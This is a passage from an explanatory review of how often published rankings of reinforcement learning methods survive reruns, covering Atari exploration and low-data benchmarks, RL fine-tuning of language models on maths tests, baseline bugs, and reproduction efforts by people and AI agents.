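where β sets the weight of the bonus. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens and give a smaller bonus for familiar ones. Its agent learned to move through 15 rooms of the game within 50 million frames. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced RND, which trains one network to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar screens, and the size of the error becomes the bonus.

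The published scores for these methods were hard to compare because the agents and training lengths differed. For example, most of the RND experiments used 1.97 billion frames, about ten times the Atari standard. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) put all the bonuses on one base agent, Dopamine's Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames with five runs per method. They tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, as had become common, and then tested the same settings on other games.

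On Montezuma's Revenge, exploration bonuses clearly helped. Random exploration did badly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. But the newer bonuses were no better than the pseudo-counts from 2016, which reached about 5,000.

On the other five of the six games that researchers had classified as hard to explore, random exploration did about as well as the bonuses, and on Gravitar it did significantly better. The classification dates from a time when DQN could not learn these games by random exploration. Rainbow is a stronger agent, so with it some of these games may no longer be exploration problems. Some of the ties may also mean little, because every method scored far below humans. On easier games such as Asterix, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while RND matched random exploration.

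Taïga and colleagues note that they used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that its inventors had found critical to its performance. The original version, for instance, could carry exploration rewards over from one game to the next, so the agent lost less reward when it lost a life. Taïga and colleagues also used only a tenth of the frames. Because they did not rerun RND as published, their results do not overturn its record on Montezuma's Revenge, but they do undermine the idea that a better bonus accounts for that record. Tuning on one game also limits the comparison, since a weight β that suits a game with almost no rewards may be too high for one with many.

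The same team's follow-up, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), concluded that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may owe more to changes in network architecture than to better exploration. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018) supports this only in part. Its bonus made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge, where the new architecture alone had no effect. But on Gravitar and Venture, scores rose substantially with the new architecture and a change to the learning target, before any bonus was added.

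### Short and long training

The length of training is also part of the task. Castro lists Atari studies that trained for between 400,000 and 200 million frames, and cites experiments in which the ranking of algorithms depended strongly on training length. But a later revision of *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* cites evidence that scores at 100 million frames predict scores at one billion on the hard exploration games.

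*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) examined short training on Atari 100k, where agents get 100,000 interactions (400,000 frames). Developers usually compared new algorithms for this benchmark with versions of Rainbow, because Rainbow was strong at 200 million frames. Korkmaz instead retrained seven older algorithms, including the 2016 dueling network, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. C51 and IQN, by contrast, learn the whole distribution of possible returns, which does well in long training.

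| Algorithm | Median, % of human reference | Mean, % of human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 23.0 | 29.2 |
| C51 | 9.4 | 31.1 |
| Double DQN | 9.2 | 31.7 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 20.5 |
| DQN | 4.8 | 15.4 |

The dueling network's median score is far above the others'. It is also higher than the published medians of the newer algorithms SimPLe, DER and OTR, the highest of which is 20.4%. Its mean score, however, is about the same as those of C51 and Double DQN and well below SimPLe's 44.3%.

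The clearest case of a missing baseline is DrQ, which trains a dueling network with added, slightly altered copies of the screen images. Its developers reported an 82% improvement over DER but did not compare DrQ with the dueling network alone. Korkmaz puts DrQ's lead over that network at 11% based on the original DrQ scores. With the scores from Agarwal and colleagues' retraining of DrQ, the dueling network alone is 15% better. The evidence that the altered images help is much weaker than the original comparison suggested.

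Korkmaz explains the change of order with a theoretical result for simple linear models. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the reward that the best possible learner loses over K episodes grows like

d√K + √d × I × K

where d is the number of features in the model and I is the error that remains however much data it gets. The first term is the cost of learning the features, and the second is the cost of using an imperfect model. Take a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the small model has lost about 4,200 and the large one 10,100. After a million episodes, the losses are about 326,000 and 110,000, so the order has reversed.

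This shows that such reversals can happen, but not that model size caused the one on Atari. Tuning could also have caused it. Korkmaz gave every older algorithm the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which DrQ's developers had chosen for an agent with a dueling network. C51 and IQN might do better with settings tuned for them, as Rainbow did on this benchmark once researchers adjusted it for training on little data.

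Korkmaz also criticises the choice of the 26 games in Atari 100k, arguing that SimPLe's developers selected games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow performed well. If so, the benchmark favoured those two algorithms, which makes the dueling network's higher median more notable. These results don't show how the older algorithms would rank on the games left out.

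## Reruns of reinforcement learning methods for language models

The agents in the comparisons so far started from random weights. Researchers now also apply reinforcement learning to language models that have already been trained extensively, and they rank the methods similarly. Luck, faulty code and unequal tuning affect these rankings too. But a language model's score can also rise because the model has learned to write its answers in the format the test requires, or because its earlier training data included the test questions.

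### How PPO, GRPO and DPO train a language model

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and a finished answer is an episode. Training starts either from a *base* model, which has only learned to continue text, or from an *instruct* model, which developers have trained to follow requests. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to copy example answers, much as in behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. On maths problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For requests with no single correct answer, developers train a second network to predict which answers people prefer and use its output as the reward.

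PPO keeps its clipped objective and value network, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. GRPO drops the value network. For each question it samples a group of answers and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

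DPO (direct preference optimisation) samples no answers during training. It uses a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and minimises

loss = −log S(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

where p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, β is a hyperparameter, and S is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more than the starting model did.

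Researchers typically compare methods by applying each one to a copy of the same starting model. They then rank the methods by the trained models' accuracy on test questions or, for open-ended requests, by how often judges prefer the models' answers. Developers also use these methods for safety training.

### Eight methods at four model sizes

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight methods in a single program, using about 240 training runs. The starting models were instruct versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems.

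The table omits two GRPO variants that did badly and includes SGRPO, the version that worked. IPO, KTO and SimPO are related to DPO. IPO uses a squared loss, KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and averages over the length of the answer. The last column uses a lenient scoring rule that accepts the answer anywhere in the response, while the other columns require a fixed format.

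| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – | – |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

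Under strict scoring, the ranking of the four methods tested at both 3B and 7B reverses between the two sizes, so Kendall's tau is −1. SimPO goes from last at 3B to first at 7B, and SFT goes from first to last. Between 1.5B and 7B, nine of the ten pairs of methods swap order, and tau is −0.8.

Much of this reversal comes from formatting. With lenient scoring, SimPO ranks fourth of five at 7B, and tau between 1.5B and 7B is only −0.2. At 3B, the untrained model scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one, so it usually finds the right answer but writes it in the wrong form. The trained 3B models reach only 41 to 44% under the lenient rule, so training made them worse at the problems, even though three of the four methods raised their official score. SFT falls from first place to last under either rule, so model size does affect the ranking, but SimPO rises to the top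 only under strict scoring.

The 7B results also rest on effectively one run per method. Li found that the seed never reached the component that shuffles the training data, so supposedly separate runs were identical. New runs with working seeds gave the same ranking at 1.5B, although SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. At 3B only DPO got a second run, and at 7B no method did. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B is only 1.4 times the standard error from testing on 1,319 questions, and that error excludes variation between training runs.

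Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and trained all the weights of the smaller models. This probably didn't cause the reversal, because the two methods gave similar scores at 3B. Unequal tuning is harder to rule out. DPO and SimPO both used β = 0.1, but β multiplies a total over the whole answer in DPO and an average per token in SimPO, so the same value has quite a different effect in each.

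On MATH, a harder test with 5,000 problems, five of the 1.5B models scored within 0.54 points of each other. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the five are tied, and the new order that Li reports on this test is weak evidence that the ranking changed.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained the original DPO and 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, five times each, and concluded that no variant significantly beat the original. With 19 tests, at least one false positive is likely at the usual 5% threshold, so Li used a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here lowers it to 0.26%.

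The original DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO, which combines a loss like DPO's with supervised training, averaged 53.9% (p = 0.013), and DPOP averaged 53.6% (p = 0.019). Both improvements were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but not after correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO averaged 38.2%, which was significantly worse than DPO even after the correction.

However, five runs are too few to show that the other versions are equal to DPO. Li's claim that five runs give 80% power to detect a one-percentage-point gap cannot be right, because DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. By the power formula given earlier, five runs would reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more, or 5.5 points with the corrected threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points may therefore be real. Li also used published default settings for every version, and tuning could change the order.

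Li reports that 12 of the 20 versions ended training with identical losses for all five seeds, yet the results list a spread in accuracy for every version. This casts some doubt on the data. If the runs were identical, their test scores should have been too, because the models always chose the most likely token.

### Tests with 30 or 40 questions

Many papers on mathematical reasoning test models on AIME, a competition with 30 questions a year, or AMC 2023, a set of 40. One more correct answer raises an AIME score by 3.3 percentage points and an AMC score by 2.5.

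Most tests of this kind let the model pick its tokens partly at random, so the same trained model's score varies between runs. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each of the 30 AIME questions, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 points. The real figure is usually lower because a model almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 4.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that many papers use as a starting point. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, and ten runs cut the standard deviation to 1.5 points.

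These seeds control only how answers are sampled. Testing one model ten times therefore gives no information about how a second training run would have turned out. The variation between training runs, which Agarwal and colleagues measured on Atari, adds to the variation from sampling.

Test settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same model on five computing clusters, AIME scores differed by up to 8 points. If each score was an average of ten tests, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest of the five, so the hardware may explain only part of the difference. They also found that a low limit on answer length cuts off long solutions, and that instruct models do worse without their usual prompt format.

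Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one set of rules but trained nothing new, so their study falls between a reanalysis and a rerun. The three OpenRS models, trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, were originally reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the starting model, so the claimed improvement became a tie. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, still beat it, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, where the starting model scored 22.3%.

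Reinforcement learning helped base models. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, from 64.3% to 79.4%, which is still below the 82.9% that Qwen's own instruct version scored. It also raised the model's AIME 2024 score by about seven points, but barely changed its AIME 2025 score (8.7% to 8.8%). Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such weaker results on the newer test as overfitting to the older one.

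### Baselines that scored too low

A gain also depends on the score before training. In an online critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than Qwen's developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues did. Prabhu also worked on the Hochlehnert study. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when properly tested.

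Two of the seven papers reported especially surprising results on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem matched the result of training it on 1,209.

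| Training | Untrained score in the paper | Untrained score, Hochlehnert and colleagues | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, 7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% |
| Correct rewards, 7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% |
| One problem, 1.5B | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% |

With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2. Random rewards then produce less than half the gain of correct rewards, instead of nearly three quarters. The gain from one problem shrinks from 37.6 points to 21.9.

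These corrected gains are rough because each is the difference between two scores measured under different test rules. Better rules might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, so their critique shows that the size of the gains is unknown, not that the gains are zero. They asked for papers to release the trained models and individual answers, which would allow others to determine the size of the gains.

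Wang and colleagues' own checks support part of the criticism. With one problem, training on correct answers raised the score from 36.0% to 72.8%. Rewarding the model for giving an answer in a readable format, right or wrong, raised it to 65.4%, which is 80% of the gain. Showing the model that problem and a solution in the prompt, with no training, gave 59.0%. For the 7B model, the same prompt gave 75.4% and training gave 79.2%.

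But when Wang and colleagues had another language model look for correct answers anywhere in the untrained model's responses, it found them in 35.8%, almost the same as the official score. This suggests the low baseline was not just a failure to read correct answers. They also found that about 40% of the small model's responses ended in repetition, which could have prevented it from reaching an answer. Most of the gain from training on one problem seems to have come from fixing this kind of failure.

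Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. The new abstract keeps the 21.4-point figure but adds that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as much as the random rewards had added.

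### Two bugs in the supervised baseline

The standard way to train reasoning models is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Several papers proposed *mixed-policy* methods, which combine the two in one stage, and reported better results than the standard approach. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to two bugs in the software used for the supervised baselines.

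The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too large for a graphics processor's memory, the program processes it in small parts and adds up their gradients before changing the weights. With one memory-saving option, DeepSpeed silently ignored the gradients from every part after the first. The second bug, in OpenRLHF and other programs, was in how they averaged the error. They averaged it within each part and then averaged the results, so if one part had 100 answer tokens and another had 900, each token in the short part counted nine times as much as one in the long part.

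Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three training runs for each version. The scores are averages over six tests.

| Supervised training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3% |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| Separate program without the bugs | 53.8% |

The agreement between the last two rows is good evidence that the team found the real cause. The mixed-policy methods ran in a program that does not use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug lowered only the scores of the methods they were compared with. SRFT, one of the mixed-policy methods, had a different advantage because its developers gave the supervised baseline a learning rate ten times lower than other papers used. That baseline scored 48.3% in Limozin and colleagues' rerun, 5.5 points below the baseline with the usual settings.

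When its initial supervised training was done correctly, the standard recipe averaged 57.0% on six maths tests, against 53.2% for SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. On the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B, the recipe scored 43.7% and the best mixed-policy method 21.5%. These results reverse the published order on maths. But on three tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT still led, with 62.5% to the recipe's 59.9%.

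Most of the mixed-policy scores come from the original papers, some of which used a different prompt for Llama. Limozin and colleagues reran two methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each on Qwen. LUFFY scored 46.3%, below its published 50.1%, so some of the gap may come from the reruns. A version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning scored 55.6% with about half as much computing as LUFFY, so extra computing does not explain the result. A mixed-policy stage might still help after proper supervised training, but nobody in these comparisons tried it.

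### When random rewards and single examples work

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, which in PPO and GRPO limits how far a token's probability can rise, here to 20% above its earlier value. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach that limit, but a token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%. Random rewards push both up and down equally often, but clipping restrains the rises of rare tokens more, so the model drifts towards outputs that were already likely. Qwen's maths models already often reasoned by writing out computer code, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same drift in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO shifted the model towards the option that was initially more likely and the older algorithm REINFORCE did not.

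Other researchers suspect that Qwen models memorised benchmark questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, completed the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also found that Qwen's apparent gains mostly brought it back to the score it gets without the official chat format.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), tested whether such results depend on how good the model already is at the task. They measured this by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% but a pass@8 of 77%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. "Operation" is a set of puzzles with newly defined arithmetic operations, and SynLogic is a collection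 of harder logic puzzles.

| Model and task | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards | One selected example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |

Training with random rewards or on a single example helped most where the model already had a high pass@k, as Qwen did on maths and both models did on Operation, while correct rewards worked in every setting. Training only on wrong answers followed a similar pattern to random rewards and single examples. Qwen reached 68.7% on MATH-500 this way, but there was no gain on SynLogic, where training only on correct answers reached 24.8%.

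The Operation results also suggest that memorisation is not the whole explanation, because neither model could complete any of those puzzles from memory. Formatting does not fully explain the results either, because rewarding format alone raised Qwen's Operation score to only 37.2%, while random rewards raised it to 53.6%. But on MATH-500, format rewards gave 55.3%, almost as much as random rewards.

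The pattern has exceptions, such as Qwen's 8.7-point gain on SynLogic from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* also has the baseline problem described by Chandak and colleagues. It reports a score of 40.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Compared with the higher figure, training with random rewards made the model worse, and training on one example made almost no difference. The study is therefore better evidence of where the surprising methods fail than of how much they help elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question.

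### Familiar errors and new ones

Comparisons of Atari or MuJoCo agents have many of the same problems: single training runs, random seeds that have no effect, faulty baseline code and a badly chosen learning rate. Wang and colleagues also reported results from the training snapshot with the highest average score across the test sets, which favours chance high scores, much as CURL's scoring rule did. Problems with answer formats, prompts and memorised test questions are largely new, because they arise only with models already trained on an enormous amount of text.

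Another new difficulty is that some tests leave very little room to tell methods apart. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO twice, once on a benchmark's training questions and once directly on its test questions. On MATH, the model scored 74.0% both times, up from 68.8% before GRPO. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% and 91.9%, up from 88.4%.

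Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot measure further progress. Another explanation is that GRPO learns little from individual questions because it mainly reinforces answers the model can already produce. This would explain why a tenth of the MATH training questions was enough to reach 73.6%. Either way, GRPO variants that start from this model have about five points to gain on MATH and three on GSM8K. Li's results show that this limit depends on the starting model, since the methods' GSM8K scores differed by up to 19 points at 1.5B parameters.

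## How often rankings change, and what the count depends on

Later studies have overturned some published rankings and confirmed others. The share overturned depends on whether a researcher counts published claims, pairs of algorithms, or random redraws of the runs or tasks, so the same results can give different percentages.

### One set of results, three percentages

Suppose that algorithms D, C, B and A appeared in that order, and that each paper after the first claimed to beat the algorithm before it. The published ranking is then A, B, C, D. Another team reruns all four on five tasks and gets these invented scores:

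| Algorithm | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 66 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 35 | 45 | 30 | 40 |

B now ranks above A, and the rest of the order is unchanged. The papers made three claims (A beats B, B beats C, C beats D) and one failed, so 33% of claims were overturned. The four algorithms form six pairs and one pair swapped, so 17% of pairs changed order. The five tasks form ten subsets of three, and A still has the highest average in four of them, so the winner changes in 40% of subsets.

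Counting pairs tends to give low figures because many pairs, such as A and D, are far apart. Claims usually concern close rivals, since a new algorithm has to beat the best recent one to attract attention.

The 40% comes from comparing the rerun with parts of itself, so it would be the same if the papers had ranked B first. The rates of 15 to 25% that Omi and colleagues found for small sets of datasets are of the same kind. These rates measure how fragile a ranking is, not how many published rankings are wrong.

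### Outcomes of the reruns

The table below counts claims that one algorithm or trained model scores higher than another. Where two measures disagree, the outcome is based on the one the original papers emphasised. "Tie" includes cases where the new data can't establish which scores higher.

| Year | Study | Order tested | Claims | Outcome | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Toromanoff and colleagues | Rainbow over DQN | 1 | held | – |
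| 2019 | Van Hasselt and colleagues; Kielak | SimPLe over Rainbow with little data | 1 | reversed | settings suited to little data |
| 2019 | Taïga and colleagues | bonuses over random exploration, and newer bonuses over pseudo-counts, on Montezuma's Revenge | 2 | 1 held, 1 tie | same base agent for all |
| 2020 | Engstrom and colleagues | PPO over TRPO on three tasks | 3 | 1 reversed, 1 tie, 1 held; explanation changed | code details |
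| 2021 | Agarwal and colleagues, rerun | CURL, OTR, SUNRISE and SPR over DER; SPR over DrQ | 5 | 1 reversed, 1 tie, 3 held (1 with a changed explanation) | scoring rules, luck |
| 2021 | Agarwal and colleagues, reanalysis | UCB-DrAC over PLR | 1 | tie | weak original evidence |
| 2021 | Hu and colleagues | QPLEX and WQMIX over QMIX | 2 | 2 ties | equal tuning |
| 2023 | Kang and colleagues | CQL over IQL over CRR | 3 | 1 tie, 2 held | code details |
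| 2024 | Voelcker and colleagues; Barkley and Fridovich-Keil | MBPO and ALM over SAC on Gym tasks | 2 | 2 held | – |
| 2025 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | five trained language models over their starting models | 5 | 3 ties, 2 held | test settings, few questions |
| 2026 | Omi and colleagues | BCQ over IQL | 1 | reversed | tuning |
| 2026 | Limozin and colleagues | mixed-policy training over the standard recipe on maths | 1 | reversed | bugs in the baseline |
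| 2026 | Korkmaz | DrQ over DER | 1 | held; explanation changed | missing baseline |
| 2026 | Li | 19 DPO variants over DPO | 19 | 1 reversed, 18 ties | few runs, default settings |

The orders for BCQ and IQL, and for CQL, IQL and CRR, come from reruns of the original versions rather than from a published claim. The table omits studies that only compared conditions within one experiment, such as Henderson and colleagues' results on HalfCheetah and Hopper, because they had no earlier order to overturn. It also omits the reanalysis of nine algorithms on the DeepMind Control Suite, which found that "most" improvements were unreliable but gave no count of claims.

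The share of claims in the table that were overturned ranges from 13% to 72%, depending on whether the count includes the DPO variants and whether it is limited to clear reversals. Reruns and reanalyses overturned 15 of 28 claims (54%) without the DPO variants and 34 of 47 (72%) with them. Almost all of the increase comes from 18 ties, some of which a larger experiment might well turn into wins. If only clear reversals count, the rate is 18% without the DPO variants and 13% with them.

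Thirteen earlier rankings held when the benchmarks were rerun, and slightly more failed to hold, not counting the DPO study. Those that held include Rainbow's lead over DQN, MBPO's lead over SAC on Gym tasks, and SPR's lead over DrQ. With standard test settings, SPR's lead in median score averaged 0.08.

Some orders outside the table were also stable. Li ranked four language-model methods in the same order at both 1.5 and 3 billion parameters: SFT, KTO, DPO, SimPO (Kendall's tau of 1). However, only DPO had more than one run at 3 billion. Omi and colleagues' ranking of tuned algorithms also changed little with new seeds.

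### Which results get rerun

A rerun takes time and computing power, so researchers are more likely to attempt one when a result looks suspicious. A failed reproduction also makes a more interesting paper than a successful one. Both effects make overturned rankings seem more common than they are.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 published rankings would fail a careful rerun, a true rate of 20%. Researchers rerun 10% of those 200 because something about them looks wrong, and 4% of the other 800. They get 20 failures and 32 confirmations. If they publish 18 of the failures but only 8 of the confirmations, 18 of the 26 published reruns, or 69%, overturn a ranking.

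The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of failures divided by the number of confirmations:

apparent odds = true odds × R × P

Here R is the probability that researchers rerun an unsound ranking divided by the probability that they rerun a sound one, and P is the probability that a failure is published divided by the probability that a confirmation is. In the example, R is 10/4 = 2.5 and P is 90/25 = 3.6, so selection multiplies the odds by 2.5 × 3.6 = 9.

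Selection could have inflated the 54%, which corresponds to odds of 15 to 13. If it multiplied the odds by 9, the true rate would be 11%. With a factor of 3, it would be 28%.

Nobody has measured R or P for reinforcement learning, and P could be below 1. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, argue that refuting a finding takes much more evidence than publishing a new one, and may require several teams. If many failed reruns stay unpublished for that reason and the combined factor is one half, the true rate would be 70%. Without data on abandoned reruns, any guess at these values would be worth little.

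### Raff's 255 papers

The best way to avoid this problem is to choose papers before knowing whether they look doubtful. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) comes fairly close. It reports on Raff's attempts to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. The papers date from 1984 to 2017 and cover machine learning in general. Raff succeeded with 162, or 63.5%.

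The study tested rankings and other kinds of claims. A paper passed if Raff's code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For comparisons with other algorithms, at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings had to match the published ones. For example, if a paper reported the best accuracy on 95% of tasks, Raff's version had to be best on at least 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Raff's paper gives this figure as 81%, which is an arithmetic error. For other claims, Raff accepted a speed-up of the right order of magnitude or, as a last resort, scores within 10% of the published ones.

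The remaining 36.5% are failed attempts at reproduction, which can't be counted as overturned rankings. Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but recalled mainly unclear notation, missing steps and missing hyperparameters, and rarely suspected that a result was false. One successful reproduction took four and a half years of intermittent work, so some failures may have needed more time.

Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered questions, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Pineau and colleagues point out that the help may not explain all of this difference, because authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to reply.

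Raff's sample makes 63.5% a poor estimate of the reproduction rate in reinforcement learning. Raff chose papers out of personal interest, many of them for a software library, and names nearest-neighbour algorithms, linear models and kernel methods as long-standing interests. Raff also never managed to reproduce a paper that required a computing cluster, and in reinforcement learning one pass through the Atari games can take hundreds of processor-days.

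### The ML Reproducibility Challenge

The ML Reproducibility Challenge invites researchers and students to test published claims. It began in 2018 with papers submitted to ICLR, and most of the first participants were students doing a final course project. Such students have less reason than a rival team to pick a paper they suspect is wrong, but they still choose which papers to test. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on verifiability in machine learning, the 2019 challenge at NeurIPS covered 173 of 1,427 accepted papers.

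*CORE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that reproduce research, counts 44 reports from the 2022 challenge, 28 of them on papers with all code and data available. Ten of those 28 (36%) reproduced the original only in part. This is almost the same as Raff's failure rate, but the similarity means little because Raff deliberately worked without the original code. The *CORE-Bench* count also treats large differences in reported values as failures, even if the order of the methods stays the same. It covers claims and scores and gives no separate figure for rankings.

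In its *MLRC 2026* announcement, NeurIPS explicitly welcomes reproductions that confirm earlier results as well as those that fail to. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 accepted papers. Only one, a reproduction of the offline method FairDICE, has a title that clearly concerns reinforcement learning. We can't estimate a rate for the field from 16 papers that had already passed peer review at a journal.

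### Replication by AI agents

AI agents have made much larger samples possible. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv ran a 19-day challenge to reproduce ICML conference papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants attempted 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266 of them, or 12%. Attempts falsified or contested at least one claim in 23% of papers.

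The 23% is the share of papers with at least one failed claim, and the share of claims that fail could be far lower. The organisers extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. If agents had tested every claim and failures were independent, a failure rate of 1.6% per claim would leave 23% of papers with at least one failure. But agents left many claims unresolved, so neither 23% nor 1.6% is a proper estimate of how many claims are false.

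Hugging Face (2026) gave participants two points for fully reproducing a claim and two for fully falsifying one, so the scoring did not favor either result. But participants chose their own papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them. The verdicts covered all kinds of claims, not just those about rankings.

SAI, a company that reviews research, audited all 168 oral presentations at ICML 2026 rather than a selection of them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了*, reports that SAI's agents completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, also reports eight papers, but out of the 92 with at least five checkable claims. Fewer than one paper in ten passed on either count. Many failures came from missing files or broken software, and four papers relied on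 models no longer available, so the audit provides little evidence about which method in a paper is better.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four AI agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without trained models, and 15% of those without code. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing allowance on average, so the agents often gave up early. A similar project, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), has agents recreate individual figures. Neither project tests whether the ranking of competing algorithms holds.

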